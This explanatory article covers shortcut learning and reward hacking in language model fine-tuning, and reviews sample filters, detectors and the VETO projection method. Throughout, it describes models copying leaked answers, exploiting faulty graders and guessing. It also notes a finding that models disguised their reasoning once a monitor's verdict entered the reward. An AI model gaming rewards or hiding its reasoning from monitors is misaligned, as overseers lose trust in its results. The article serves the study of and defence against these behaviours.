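# Filtering and re-ranking training samples to prevent shortcut learning in language model fine-tuning

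## Shortcuts in fine-tuning and what sample selection can change

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a narrower set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming. The model can finish with high scores but little of the intended skill, because something in the training data or the grader allowed an easier route to the right answers. Researchers call such a route a shortcut. One family of remedies computes a number for each training sample, called the shortcut indicator, which is meant to show how far the sample teaches or uses a shortcut. Developers then remove the suspicious samples, give them less weight, or change their place in the training order.

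### A problem number that gives the answer away

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a shortcut into about 24,000 mathematics problems by putting the correct answer in front of each, where it looks like the problem's number in a list. One prompt begins with "0." and then describes a horse that moves around a chessboard like a knight. The horse earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square, gives up one carrot per move, and may leave once it is back where it started. The task is to find the most carrots it can gain overall. A knight lands on the opposite colour with every move, so half the moves of any round trip end on black. The carrots earned therefore equal the carrots given up, and the answer is 0.

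The trained model reached the answer differently. It counted 128 carrots earned and 126 paid, calculated a profit of 2, and wrote that this needed checking. It then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would always pay more than it earned. The grader compares only the final answer with the key, so the attempt received full reward.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the same construction to test a detector. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, once on clean prompts and once on prompts with the leaked answer. They counted a test answer as truly correct only if it stayed correct when a wrong number was placed before the problem. On that measure, the model trained on clean prompts scored 48.4% and the model trained with leaked answers scored 5.7%. The second model scored 67.9% when the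 right number was placed before the problem.

This leak is artificial and gives away more than most, but leaks also occur in practice. Wang, Joshi and colleagues point to coding agents that looked at later versions of a code base, which already contained the fix the agents had to write.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature or strategy that produces the right answer or earns the reward in training but fails when the data or the grader changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder test conditions. Other authors use the terms "spurious correlations" or "the Clever Hans effect". The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists typical cues, such as a negation word that tends to appear with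 one label, words that the question shares with the passage, and the position of an answer option.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they carry, which helps to keep shortcuts apart from two other failures. A model that simply lacks the skill already fails on the training data. A model that has memorised its answers passes there and fails on fresh problems from the same source. A shortcut passes both and breaks only on data that differ in a systematic way. So a held-out test set is no protection if it comes from the same source: with the answers still in the problem numbers, it would have shown the 67.9% and raised no alarm. (Usage varies. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, count memorised answers among the shortcuts.)

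Label noise is a separate problem in which the labels are wrong, unlike those in the horse problem. Cao and colleagues argue that filters that look for wrong labels or unusual loss values miss shortcut samples, because these samples usually have correct labels and reduce the training loss efficiently.

The exception is a faulty grader. In another of Wang, Joshi and colleagues' set-ups, the grader accepted any negative number, and the models learned to put a minus sign in front of the result after otherwise normal working. Unlike random errors in an answer key, this error in the reward is regular, so a model can learn it. Guessing is a third shortcut, and it needs neither a leak nor a faulty grader. A model can earn reward this way when a question has only a few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test.

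A suspicious prompt such as "0. A horse stands at the corner" does no harm to a model that ignores the number. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore classify the response, rather than the prompt, as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. For a faulty grader, they keep the response unchanged and mark it again with a sound grader. On this definition, the same prompt can be harmless early in training and harmful later.

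### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce given solutions token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt x and a solution y the loss is

loss(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training lowers its average over all samples. If the model gives the next correct token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds 0.11.

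Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written solutions. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and an automatic check scores the outcome, for instance by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests on a program. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used algorithm for this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own training run), and the algorithm compares each rollout with its group:

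advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a prompt has eight rollouts, and the grader scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

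Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so training weights the false count of carrots in the horse rollout the same as the final 0.

The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true reward is the score that a perfect check of the intended task would give. For the horse problem, the proxy checks whether the final answer matches the key, while the true reward also requires sound working. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) that the functions rank in opposite order. In its example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore scores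 higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but lower on the true reward.

### Why training favours the easy route

Neither the SFT loss nor the outcome reward measures how the model reaches its answer. The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each token, whether the model derives that probability from the preceding steps or from the number in front of the problem. The outcome reward depends only on the final answer.

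Training also favors shortcuts because models can learn them quickly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this directly by making the leaked answer harder to use. They replaced it with a small calculation, so that 12 became 3×3+3, and varied the number of arithmetic steps from none to three. With the plain answer, a 7-billion-parameter model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added arithmetic step delayed the rise in reward, but all versions still ended near the maximum.

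Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why training favours shortcuts. The usual classification loss, which includes the token loss above, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent tends to find simple functions. GRPO has an effect similar to the first. Once every rollout in a group succeeds by copying, all advantages are zero, so the group provides no signal for learning the real solution.

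Hard problems make this worse. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a check of rollouts with correct final answers, the reasoning was better on problems where the model's initial success rate was higher. So a correct answer to a problem that the model almost never solves is more likely to be a flawed positive, correct with faulty reasoning. GRPO also reinforces this kind of rollout most strongly, as the +2.65 above shows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. In the experiments in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), shortcuts also became more common as tasks grew more complex.

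Outcome rewards do not always have this effect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that in some tasks the written steps still affected the answer after training, provided they had affected it before. In other tasks, such as matrix manipulation, accuracy could rise while the steps shrank to a rough plan or a partial restatement of the question.

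### What selection can change

If the engineers knew that the problem number revealed the answer, they would delete it. Sample selection is for cases where nobody has noticed such a cue, or where removing it would spoil the task.

*DeepSeekMath* offers a convenient way to see what selection does, because it writes SFT, GRPO and several other methods as one formula. In each of them the update is an average, over samples and their tokens, of

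coefficient × ∇ log p(token | everything before it)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the token more likely. In SFT the coefficient is 1 throughout. In GRPO it is essentially the advantage, with a correction that keeps the model near a reference version of itself. In rejection fine-tuning, where the model writes many solutions and then undergoes SFT on those that pass a test, the solutions that fail drop out of the average.

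Filtering removes every sample whose indicator passes a threshold, which is equivalent to multiplying its loss by a coefficient of 0. Down-weighting keeps the sample but uses a coefficient between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues prefer down-weighting because a sample that encourages a shortcut may also contain reasoning worth learning. Re-ranking doesn't change the coefficient. It sorts the samples by the indicator, either to keep the best ones within a fixed budget or to set the training order.

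In GRPO, a filter's effect also depends on whether it is applied before or after the advantages are computed. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts in the group of eight looks like a shortcut. Setting its coefficient to 0 after computing the advantages leaves the other correct rollout's advantage at +1.73. Removing it beforehand raises that advantage to +2.45, because the other rollout is then the only correct one among seven.

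The unit of selection differs too, and a method that suits one unit may make no sense for another.

| Sample | Where training uses it | What goes when it is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | SFT and reinforcement learning | The problem and every solution or rollout that belongs to it |
| Prompt with a written solution | SFT | One worked solution; others to the same problem can stay |
| Rollout | Reinforcement learning, rejection fine-tuning | One attempt by the model; the problem stays |
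| Preference pair (a better and a worse answer to one prompt) | Training a reward model, or training the model directly on the comparison | One comparison |

Developers can screen prompts, written solutions and preference pairs before training starts. The model generates rollouts during reinforcement learning, so developers have to screen them either inside the training loop, between scoring and update, or while training is paused. Wang, Pham and colleagues paused reinforcement learning before copying had become dominant, had the model write solutions to the whole training set, kept the ones with correct answers, filtered those with their indicator, and ran SFT on what was left.

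### An indicator is a proxy too

Filtering and re-ranking both depend on the indicator, which is a proxy for whether a sample teaches a shortcut, just as a proxy reward is a stand-in for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, and the theorem is about rewards, not filters, but it is still a reason not to expect a score that is safe to optimise without limit.

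Indicators of shortcut learning can err in both directions. Several treat an early answer as suspicious, but a model may also solve an easy problem immediately and write out the steps afterwards. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect such cases to inflate their own score. Indicators can also miss shortcuts. In the programming experiments of Wang, Pham and colleagues, a strong language model classified as honest 94% to 100% of the solutions it read from the better of two groups. The counterfactual test, which swaps the hint for a wrong one, put the honest share of that group at 55% to 59%. The language model read only the 16 most typical solutions, which may account for part of the gap. It still ranked the two groups correctly, which is enough for some purposes.

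An indicator can also become less reliable once it is used in training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues considered penalising high values of their score during training but advised caution, because they expect a model trained this way to learn shortcuts that score low. They did not test this, but they cite an earlier finding that models learned to disguise their reasoning once a monitor's verdict became part of the reward. Filtering once before SFT carries less of this risk, since the model that wrote the solutions was not trained against the filter. In a reinforcement learning loop, the same filter acts at every update, and shortcuts it fails to flag keep earning reward.

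## Getting cases where the shortcut is known

An indicator gives each sample a score, but an engineer needs labelled cases to choose a cutoff for filtering. These are samples whose status she knows from some source other than the indicator. She can use them to measure how often solutions with a given score, such as 0.7, really came from a shortcut. She can also measure how many shortcuts a filter lets through and how many good samples it throws away.

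Researchers get labelled cases by planting a cue that predicts the answer, by running a counterfactual test on existing samples, or by having people or a strong model judge the reasoning. Many studies combine these methods.

### Planting a cue

The problem number that gives away the answer is a planted cue. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also planted cues in programming tasks. In one version, the prompt contained a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to admit any use of the solution. In another, the grader gave full reward to every program that contained the word "else".

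A cue can also come from selecting examples without editing them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set made by keeping only positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that do not. A model trained on it learns to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears. The 4,279 counterexamples serve as the test set. A careless filter could create a shortcut in the same way.

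*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) sets two conditions for a planted case, which its creators check by running reference solutions. An honest solution must exist, and the best shortcut must earn more than the best honest solution:

max reward (honest solutions) < max reward (shortcut solutions)

If a problem has no honest solution, we can't tell whether a model that takes the shortcut prefers it. The second condition is stricter than most designs require. With the leaked problem number, honest work and copying both earn a reward of 1, and the only difference is that copying is easier.

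Planted cues are cruder than real ones. Wang, Joshi and colleagues note that their "else" programs are often logically implausible, which makes them easier to catch. The researchers expect real loopholes to be subtler, so a detector that does well on planted cues may do worse on real ones. Planting a cue also shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the model took it.

### The counterfactual test

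For a hint in the prompt, Wang, Joshi and colleagues answer that question with a counterfactual test, and Wang, Pham and colleagues use the same rule:

1. Give the model the problem with the right answer as the hint. Keep the response only if its final answer is correct.
2. Replace the hint with a wrong answer, leave the task as it was, and let the model respond again.
3. If the model is correct both times, label the response genuine. If it is correct only with the right hint, label the response shortcut use.

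For the horse problem, the tester would replace the 0 in front with, say, 14. A model that still answers 0 passes, and one that now answers 14 was copying. Wang, Joshi and colleagues chose a wrong hint because it is a stricter test than no hint. A model that can solve the problem but copies whenever it can would pass if the tester only deleted the number.

The rule measures whether the answer depends on the hint, which is not quite the same as whether the model used the hint. Suppose the model works out 0 and looks at the problem number only to check its result. If it sees 14, it may recheck its working and keep 0, in which case the label is "genuine" even though the hint played a part. It may also abandon its correct answer for 14, in which case the label is "shortcut use" even though the original working was sound. A pass also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a model can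 reach the right answer twice through the same faulty argument.

Sampling a second response also introduces random errors. If a model solves a problem without using the hint 60% of the time, a single repeat will mislabel 40% of those successes as shortcut use, even if the wrong hint has no effect on the model. Several repeats would give a better estimate but take more compute.

When the grader is faulty, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* compares the results of checking the same output in two ways, which requires no access to the model's internals. *SimHack* (2026) applies a similar idea to code and adds a third label, "other". In one of its environments, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program can earn full reward by passing only those. A program is labeled a hack if it passes every example test but none of the held-out tests. If it passes only some of the held-out tests, it is labeled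 "other", because an honest attempt that misses a few cases would get the same result.

Results alone can also hide an attempted shortcut. *HACKTRACE* (2026) therefore labels the attempt and its success separately, based on the finished code. A shortcut counts as an attempt even if it fails the visible tests or happens to pass the hidden ones. The latter occurred in 150 runs where the model could not edit the test file. Keeping shortcut code out of a training set requires the attempt label, because SFT would also teach the model the failed shortcuts.

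### Judging the reasoning

Some shortcuts, such as guessing on a multiple-choice test, involve nothing that can be swapped. For AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from a law school admission test, Wang, Pham and colleagues had GPT-5 read each response and mark the reasoning 1 or 0. To earn a 1, the response had to meet several criteria, including using only the stated rules, never contradicting itself and considering every necessary case. This catches lucky guesses, but it also puts genuine reasoning that overlooks one case in the same class as a guess.

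*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether the model derived its correct answer to a science question or guessed a candidate and then verified it. The judge's instructions are about 1,900 words long.

How far to trust a judge depends on the evidence it is given, and prose explanations are weaker evidence than shortcuts observable in code. *HACKTRACE* reports that a second model agreed with its labels of such observable shortcuts on 95.9% of 107,035 runs, and that a human audit assisted by a language model agreed on 97.0% of 305 runs. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judge models both classified 681 runs as reward hacking, but the agents' prose identified the shortcut or questioned the method in only 59.3% of them. In the rest, a judge given only the prose would have found at most a general remark about overfitting.

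Wang, Pham and colleagues also compared their judge with the counterfactual test on mathematics. In the worse of the two groups, the judge classified 44% of solutions as honest after 5 training steps, while the test classified 36% as honest. After 20 steps, when copying had become dominant, the figures were 31% and 4.5%. A judge may therefore be most lenient when shortcuts are most common, but the size of the gap is uncertain because this judge again classified only 16 solutions per group.

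### How reliable a cue must be

Anyone who plants a cue has to decide how closely it should match the answer. A developer who finds a real cue similarly has to work out how weak that match must become before the model no longer learns to rely on it.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how closely a cue matched the type of question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 30 steps on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. The cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags, and it had no bearing on which tool the model needed. When the match was strongest, every factual question carried the instruction and no mathematics problem did. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the instruction and compared how often it searched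 the web.

| Share of training prompts with the cue that called for search | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school problems that were not used in training. A model trained without any cue showed differences of +1.5 and +1.8, so the values at 70% and below are about what chance would produce. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but the evidence comes from one cue, one model and a single run at each level. Yang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the threshold holds for other cues and scales of training.

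Even a perfect match did not always produce a shortcut. When the researchers put code-related cues, such as a notebook header, on every mathematics problem, the model did not start calling Python on factual questions to a comparable extent. The model had made little progress in mathematics, where validation accuracy stayed at 45% to 50%, while accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The cue's meaning also mattered, as code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 points for a cue that resembled a web index entry. If a planted cue has no effect, it may therefore be a poor fit for the task, or the model may not yet have learned the behaviour the cue would trigger.

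*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared only two levels, but with better controls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to rate image quality, rewarding ratings close to the average human score. They added a text cue to each prompt. In the correlated version, one variant of the cue appeared with high-quality images and the other with low-quality images in about 90% of cases. In the independent version, they shuffled the same cues. One of the four cues was a neutral sentence that appeared either once or eight times.

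With that cue, the correlated model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.891 with human scores when the test cues matched the training pattern, and 0.594 when the researchers reversed them. The independent model's correlation stayed between 0.822 and 0.825 throughout. Reversing cues that stated the quality outright reduced the correlation to about zero for the correlated models. Reversing an arbitrary letter cue, A or B, reduced it only from 0.843 to 0.799.

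When the researchers removed the repeated sentence, the correlated model scored 0.827, as good as its control. A test that only deletes the cue would have missed the model's dependence on it, which supports using a wrong hint in the counterfactual test.

Shuffling also removed a weakness the model had before training. When the same image came with a supposed preliminary rating of 4.50 instead of 1.50, the untrained model raised its score by 0.82 points on average. The shift was 0.007 after training with shuffled ratings and 1.37 after training with correlated ratings.

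Work on image classifiers is evidence against a universal threshold. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) overlaid textures on pictures of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. On pictures where the two conflicted, networks trained from scratch followed the texture 6.8% of the time when the match was at chance (10%), 29.0% at a 25% match, 55.8% at 50% and 74.7% at 75%. The increase was gradual, with no safe range above chance. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the search tool, because a 50% match is chance with two options but well above chance with ten. The benefit of a weak match also did not last. After a single pass through data in which the texture always matched, the networks that had started at chance followed it 82.7% of the time.

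A cue can be reliable without being common. Wang, Joshi and colleagues placed hints in only about 25% of their mathematics data, and the model still learned to copy them because every hint was correct. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns, such as an irrelevant date in the preferred answer, in 10% or 90% of the training data. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but in some mathematics settings it held steady or rose slightly. They measured accuracy on broader test data and did not swap the cue, so a steady score does not prove that a model ignored it.

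When developers can't remove every case of a shortcut from the training data, weakening the correlation may be enough. Suppose 500 prompts contain a cue, and in 450 of them it points to the right answer. To lower the match from 90% to 70%, a developer could drop about 333 of the 450, or keep them all and add about 143 counterexamples. If there are no counterexamples, dropping prompts makes the cue rarer but still always right. This approach assumes that the threshold for one search cue holds elsewhere, which no one has tested.

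### What a detector's score means for the data that remain

Labelled cases let a developer measure a detector's errors. For example, if 3,000 (30%) of 10,000 traces with correct answers use a shortcut, a detector that catches 80% of the shortcut traces and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones will flag 2,400 shortcut traces and 700 genuine ones. Filtering removes these 3,100 traces and leaves 6,900, of which 600 (8.7%) use a shortcut.

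Precision is the share of flagged traces that really are shortcuts, here 2,400 / 3,100 = 77%. Recall is the share of all shortcuts that the detector flags, here 80%. F1, the measure that both papers by Wang and colleagues report, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79

Precision and F1 depend on how common shortcuts are, even if the detector stays the same:

| Shortcuts before filtering | Traces removed | Genuine traces among them | Shortcuts after filtering | Precision | F1 |
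|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | 950 | 1.2% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 3,100 | 700 | 8.7% | 77% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 7,300 | 100 | 66.7% | 99% | 0.88 |

F1 is highest in the last row, even though two thirds of the traces left after filtering are shortcuts. A detector that flagged every trace in that row would have an even higher F1, 0.95, but would leave nothing to train on. In the first row, F1 is poor and the filter discards 950 good traces, but the filtered set is almost clean.

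The share of shortcuts changes during reinforcement learning. In experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, it reached 92% on mathematics after 20 steps and 81% on programming after 300. An F1 score from one checkpoint is therefore hard to apply to another unless the share of shortcuts is reported with it.

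## Indicators from removing or altering part of the input

The counterfactual test labels a response by swapping a known hint. For training sets with no known hint, a similar indicator measures how much the model's answer, loss or score changes when the input is changed.

A partial-input test removes a part of the input that should be necessary, such as the picture a question refers to. If the model still answers correctly, it may have guessed or remembered the answer, or the rest of the input may contain a shortcut. Other tests alter something that should not matter, such as the layout of an answer, and a large change in the model's output is the warning sign.

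### Hypothesis-only baselines and AFLite

Partial-input tests became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues separately trained classifiers that were given only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large dataset written by crowd workers, such classifiers chose the right label about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing, because the workers' wording was correlated with the labels. For example, someone who has to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" may well write "Nobody is playing", so a negation suggests contradiction even without the premise.

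A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but a filter also needs a score for each example. AFLite, an algorithm that Le Bras and colleagues analysed in 2020, computes one in a loop:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset and discard that part. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a fixed list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
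3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the splits that held it out. An example that 36 of 40 classifiers got right scores 0.9.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided they exceed a threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with what is left. Stop when the dataset reaches its target size or too few examples exceed the threshold.

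AFLite restricts the classifier rather than the input. It assumes that if a linear classifier can reliably predict a label, then predicting it probably doesn't require the intended reasoning. That can be wrong, since some examples are simply easy, and AFLite removes those too. Unlike many newer filters, AFLite trains on the dataset before it scores the examples, so it can detect patterns that a model would only pick up in training.

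### Dropping problems that need no image

Developers now use partial-input tests mostly for models that read images or video as well as text, because their inputs are easy to separate. ByteDance's *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes the preparation of reinforcement learning data for two such models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. ByteDance started with about 80,000 candidate problems in science and mathematics and removed those solvable without the image. It also filtered by difficulty and turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to reduce reward hacking. Because ByteDance applied these steps together, the models' final scores do not show what the image filter contributed.

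A yes-or-no test discards information about how much the image helps. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, use the loss instead, which gives a continuous score for supervised fine-tuning:

score = loss(answer | question) − loss(answer | question, image)

For the first term, they hide only the image from the model. A score well above zero means the image makes the written answer much easier to predict. A score near zero means the text was enough, and a negative score means the image made the prediction worse, often because the answer is wrong. In one example, which scores −1.21, the question is whether a scene is outdoors, the picture shows a furnished room, and the given answer is "yes". Questions about a cow's horns and surroundings score 0.21, and a request to describe regions of a picture identified only by their coordinates scores 3.47.

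Dong and colleagues remove every sample with a score of zero or below, group the questions into 20 clusters by meaning, and keep the highest-scoring samples in each cluster. A single ranking would favour the kinds of task that depend more on the image. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15% of LLaVA-665K, a set of about 665,000 image instructions, chosen this way reached 100.2% of the average benchmark performance it had with all the data. A random 15% gave 94.2%, and choosing the highest scores without clustering gave 97.0%. Ranking by the text-only loss alone gave 95.6%, so the subtraction helps.

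However, these are ordinary benchmark scores, and Dong and colleagues do not report how well the trained models answer without the image. The gain could come from removing wrong labels as much as from removing shortcuts.

For reinforcement learning, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth in the Few*, compare outcomes rather than losses. The model answers each problem several times with the image and several times without it, and the indicator is the difference between the two success rates:

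D = share correct with image − share correct without image

Li and colleagues keep only problems whose D is at least half a standard deviation above the average. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this step alone raised scores on four benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Their full method adds a check of the model's attention and a step for difficult problems. After training on data from the full method, the model answered a larger share of one benchmark's questions correctly with the image but incorrectly without it.

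Li and colleagues replace problems that the model always solves with hard ones that it solves at least once, because D does not distinguish problems that are easy without the image from problems that are too hard even with it. If the model succeeds in all five attempts both with and without the image, D is 0, and the problem is a good candidate for removal. D is also 0 if the model fails every attempt in both conditions, but that problem may depend entirely on the image and be too hard for the model. A problem that the model solves once in five attempts with the image and never without it has a D of only 0.2, so it may fall below the threshold even though it could be worth training on.

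### A blind filter that did not prevent the shortcut

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) ran the most demanding test of this kind of filter in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, measuring the model's performance without the video both before and after training. Their training data came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short clips in which people handle objects. Each clip's label is an action template, such as "moving X left". The researchers turned each clip into a multiple-choice question whose wrong options describe similar actions, such as "moving X right", so that answering should require the video.

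They then filtered out questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without the video. They gave the model each question three times, with the options in a new order each time, and removed the question if all three answers were correct. With four options, pure guessing would get all three right only once in 64 attempts, so the rule removes few questions by accident. But it also misses many questions that the model can usually answer from the text. A question with an 80% chance of a correct answer each time would still survive about half the time. The filter reduced the training pool from 63,526 to 56,922 questions, and the researchers applied the same rule to the evaluation set.

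Then they ran SFT:

| Accuracy | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SSv2, with video | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| SSv2, text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test, with video | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Perception Test, text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

The blind filter had removed text-solvable questions from the training data, but the trained model could answer half of the SSv2 questions without seeing the video. On Perception Test, which has different videos and freely worded options, training did not change accuracy with the video but raised text-only accuracy by 17 points.

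Part of each rise is a side effect of the filter. It removes questions that the base model answers correctly using the text alone, so the base model scores below chance on those that remain. Chance on SSv2 is 25.7%, so about 6 of the 30.5 points only bring the model up to chance, and the other 24 are a real gain. Perception Test has three options per question, so chance is about 33% and only 5 of the 17 points are a real gain. The rises are therefore weaker evidence that the shortcut carries over to new data than they first appear.

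A second measurement supports it, though. Shin and colleagues calculated how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options, on a scale where 100% means all options are equally likely. On Perception Test without the video, the base model was at about 82% and the fine-tuned model at 33%. So without the video, the fine-tuned model often committed to an answer and was usually wrong.

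Changing the amount of training did not prevent the shortcut, which appeared in the first pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 training questions. All seven models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, gained at least 20 percentage points in text-only accuracy on SSv2. Text-only accuracy rose less on two further datasets with freely worded questions, by 8.1 points on NExT-QA and 11.6 points on STAR.

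### Why the filter missed it

The blind filter removes questions that the base model can already answer from the text. It can't remove a pattern that the base model does not yet use but can learn in training.

Shin and colleagues do not identify the pattern, but it may come from how they built the questions. They grouped the action templates into 16 families of similar actions, eight of which contain only two templates. To give questions from these eight families four options, they added two related templates that are never the correct answer to those questions. The base model has no information about this, but a model trained on thousands of such questions can learn to rule out the two fillers and guess between the remaining options. It would then score 50% on those families, which supply 43% of the evaluation questions, and about 36% on the whole set. That would explain a little under half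 of the rise above chance. Some of the rest could come from differences in how often each template is correct. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows how a question can pass the blind filter and still teach a shortcut.

Reshuffling the options before every pass through the data made almost no difference, and text-only accuracy still rose by 30.2 points. This fits the explanation, because a filler is recognisable from its wording in any position.

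An obvious improvement would be to train a text-only model on the dataset first and filter with that, similar to AFLite. Shin and colleagues did not try this, but they tried a related change to the loss. They trained a copy of the model on text alone and used its predictions to reduce the learning signal from questions the copy could answer. With this change, text-only accuracy rose by 13.3 points instead of 30.5, ending about 7 points above chance. So a trained text-only model does find much of what the untrained one misses, but using its predictions this way also lowered accuracy with the video, from 89.6% to 83.4% in a single run.

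### Keeping the update away from text-only directions

Shin and colleagues propose restricting what the model can learn from the training data while leaving the data unchanged. Their method, VETO, is designed for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning technique that keeps each layer's original weights W fixed and learns a small addition ΔW = BA.

Before training, the researchers run 400 questions through the base model without the video. For each layer they collect the activations h, the lists of numbers that enter the layer, and compute

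C = average of h hᵀ

The main directions of C are those along which text-only activations are largest. VETO keeps as many of them as are needed to account for 95% of the total and puts them in a matrix U. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this takes about 250 directions out of 3,584. After every training step, the method removes the part of the update that responds to these directions:

P = I − U Uᵀ, and A becomes A P

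Suppose a layer had only two inputs, one carrying text and the other carrying something that appears only with the video. If A is (2, 5) and the activation is (3, 1), the update outputs 2×3 + 5×1 = 11. The projection changes A to (0, 5), which reduces the output to 5. The layer still responds to text as it did before training, because W has not changed, but it can't learn a new response to the text direction.

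The separation is less clean in the real model. Adding the video only reduces the share of activation energy in the blocked directions at the text positions from 95% to about 88%. The model can still learn from the part outside those directions.

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with VETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2, with video | 49.1% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| SSv2, text only | 19.3% | 49.8% | 25.3% |
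| Perception Test, with video | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Perception Test, text only | 21.3% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

With VETO, text-only accuracy on SSv2 ended at chance, while accuracy with the video was almost the same as after ordinary SFT, so the model evidently did not need the shortcut to do well on SSv2. VETO also scored 1.5 to 3.4 points higher than ordinary SFT on five benchmarks outside the training data. On one of these, MVBench, VETO only matched the base model, while ordinary SFT scored below both.

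The choice of directions accounts for the effect. When the researchers blocked the same number of random directions, the shortcut remained and text-only accuracy rose by 30.4 points. Timing also matters. When they projected only at the start, the update drifted back and text-only accuracy rose by 30.0 points. Projecting once after training removed the shortcut but reduced accuracy with the video to 82.4%, because the model had already come to rely on what the projection removed.

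VETO blocks every new use of the text, including legitimate ones, and any part of the shortcut that lies outside the blocked directions can still form. Shin and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions about video. It also requires an input that can be split into a part that should be insufficient on its own and a part that should supply the evidence. It would therefore not help with the leaked problem numbers until someone had noticed the leak.

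### Building tasks that require the image

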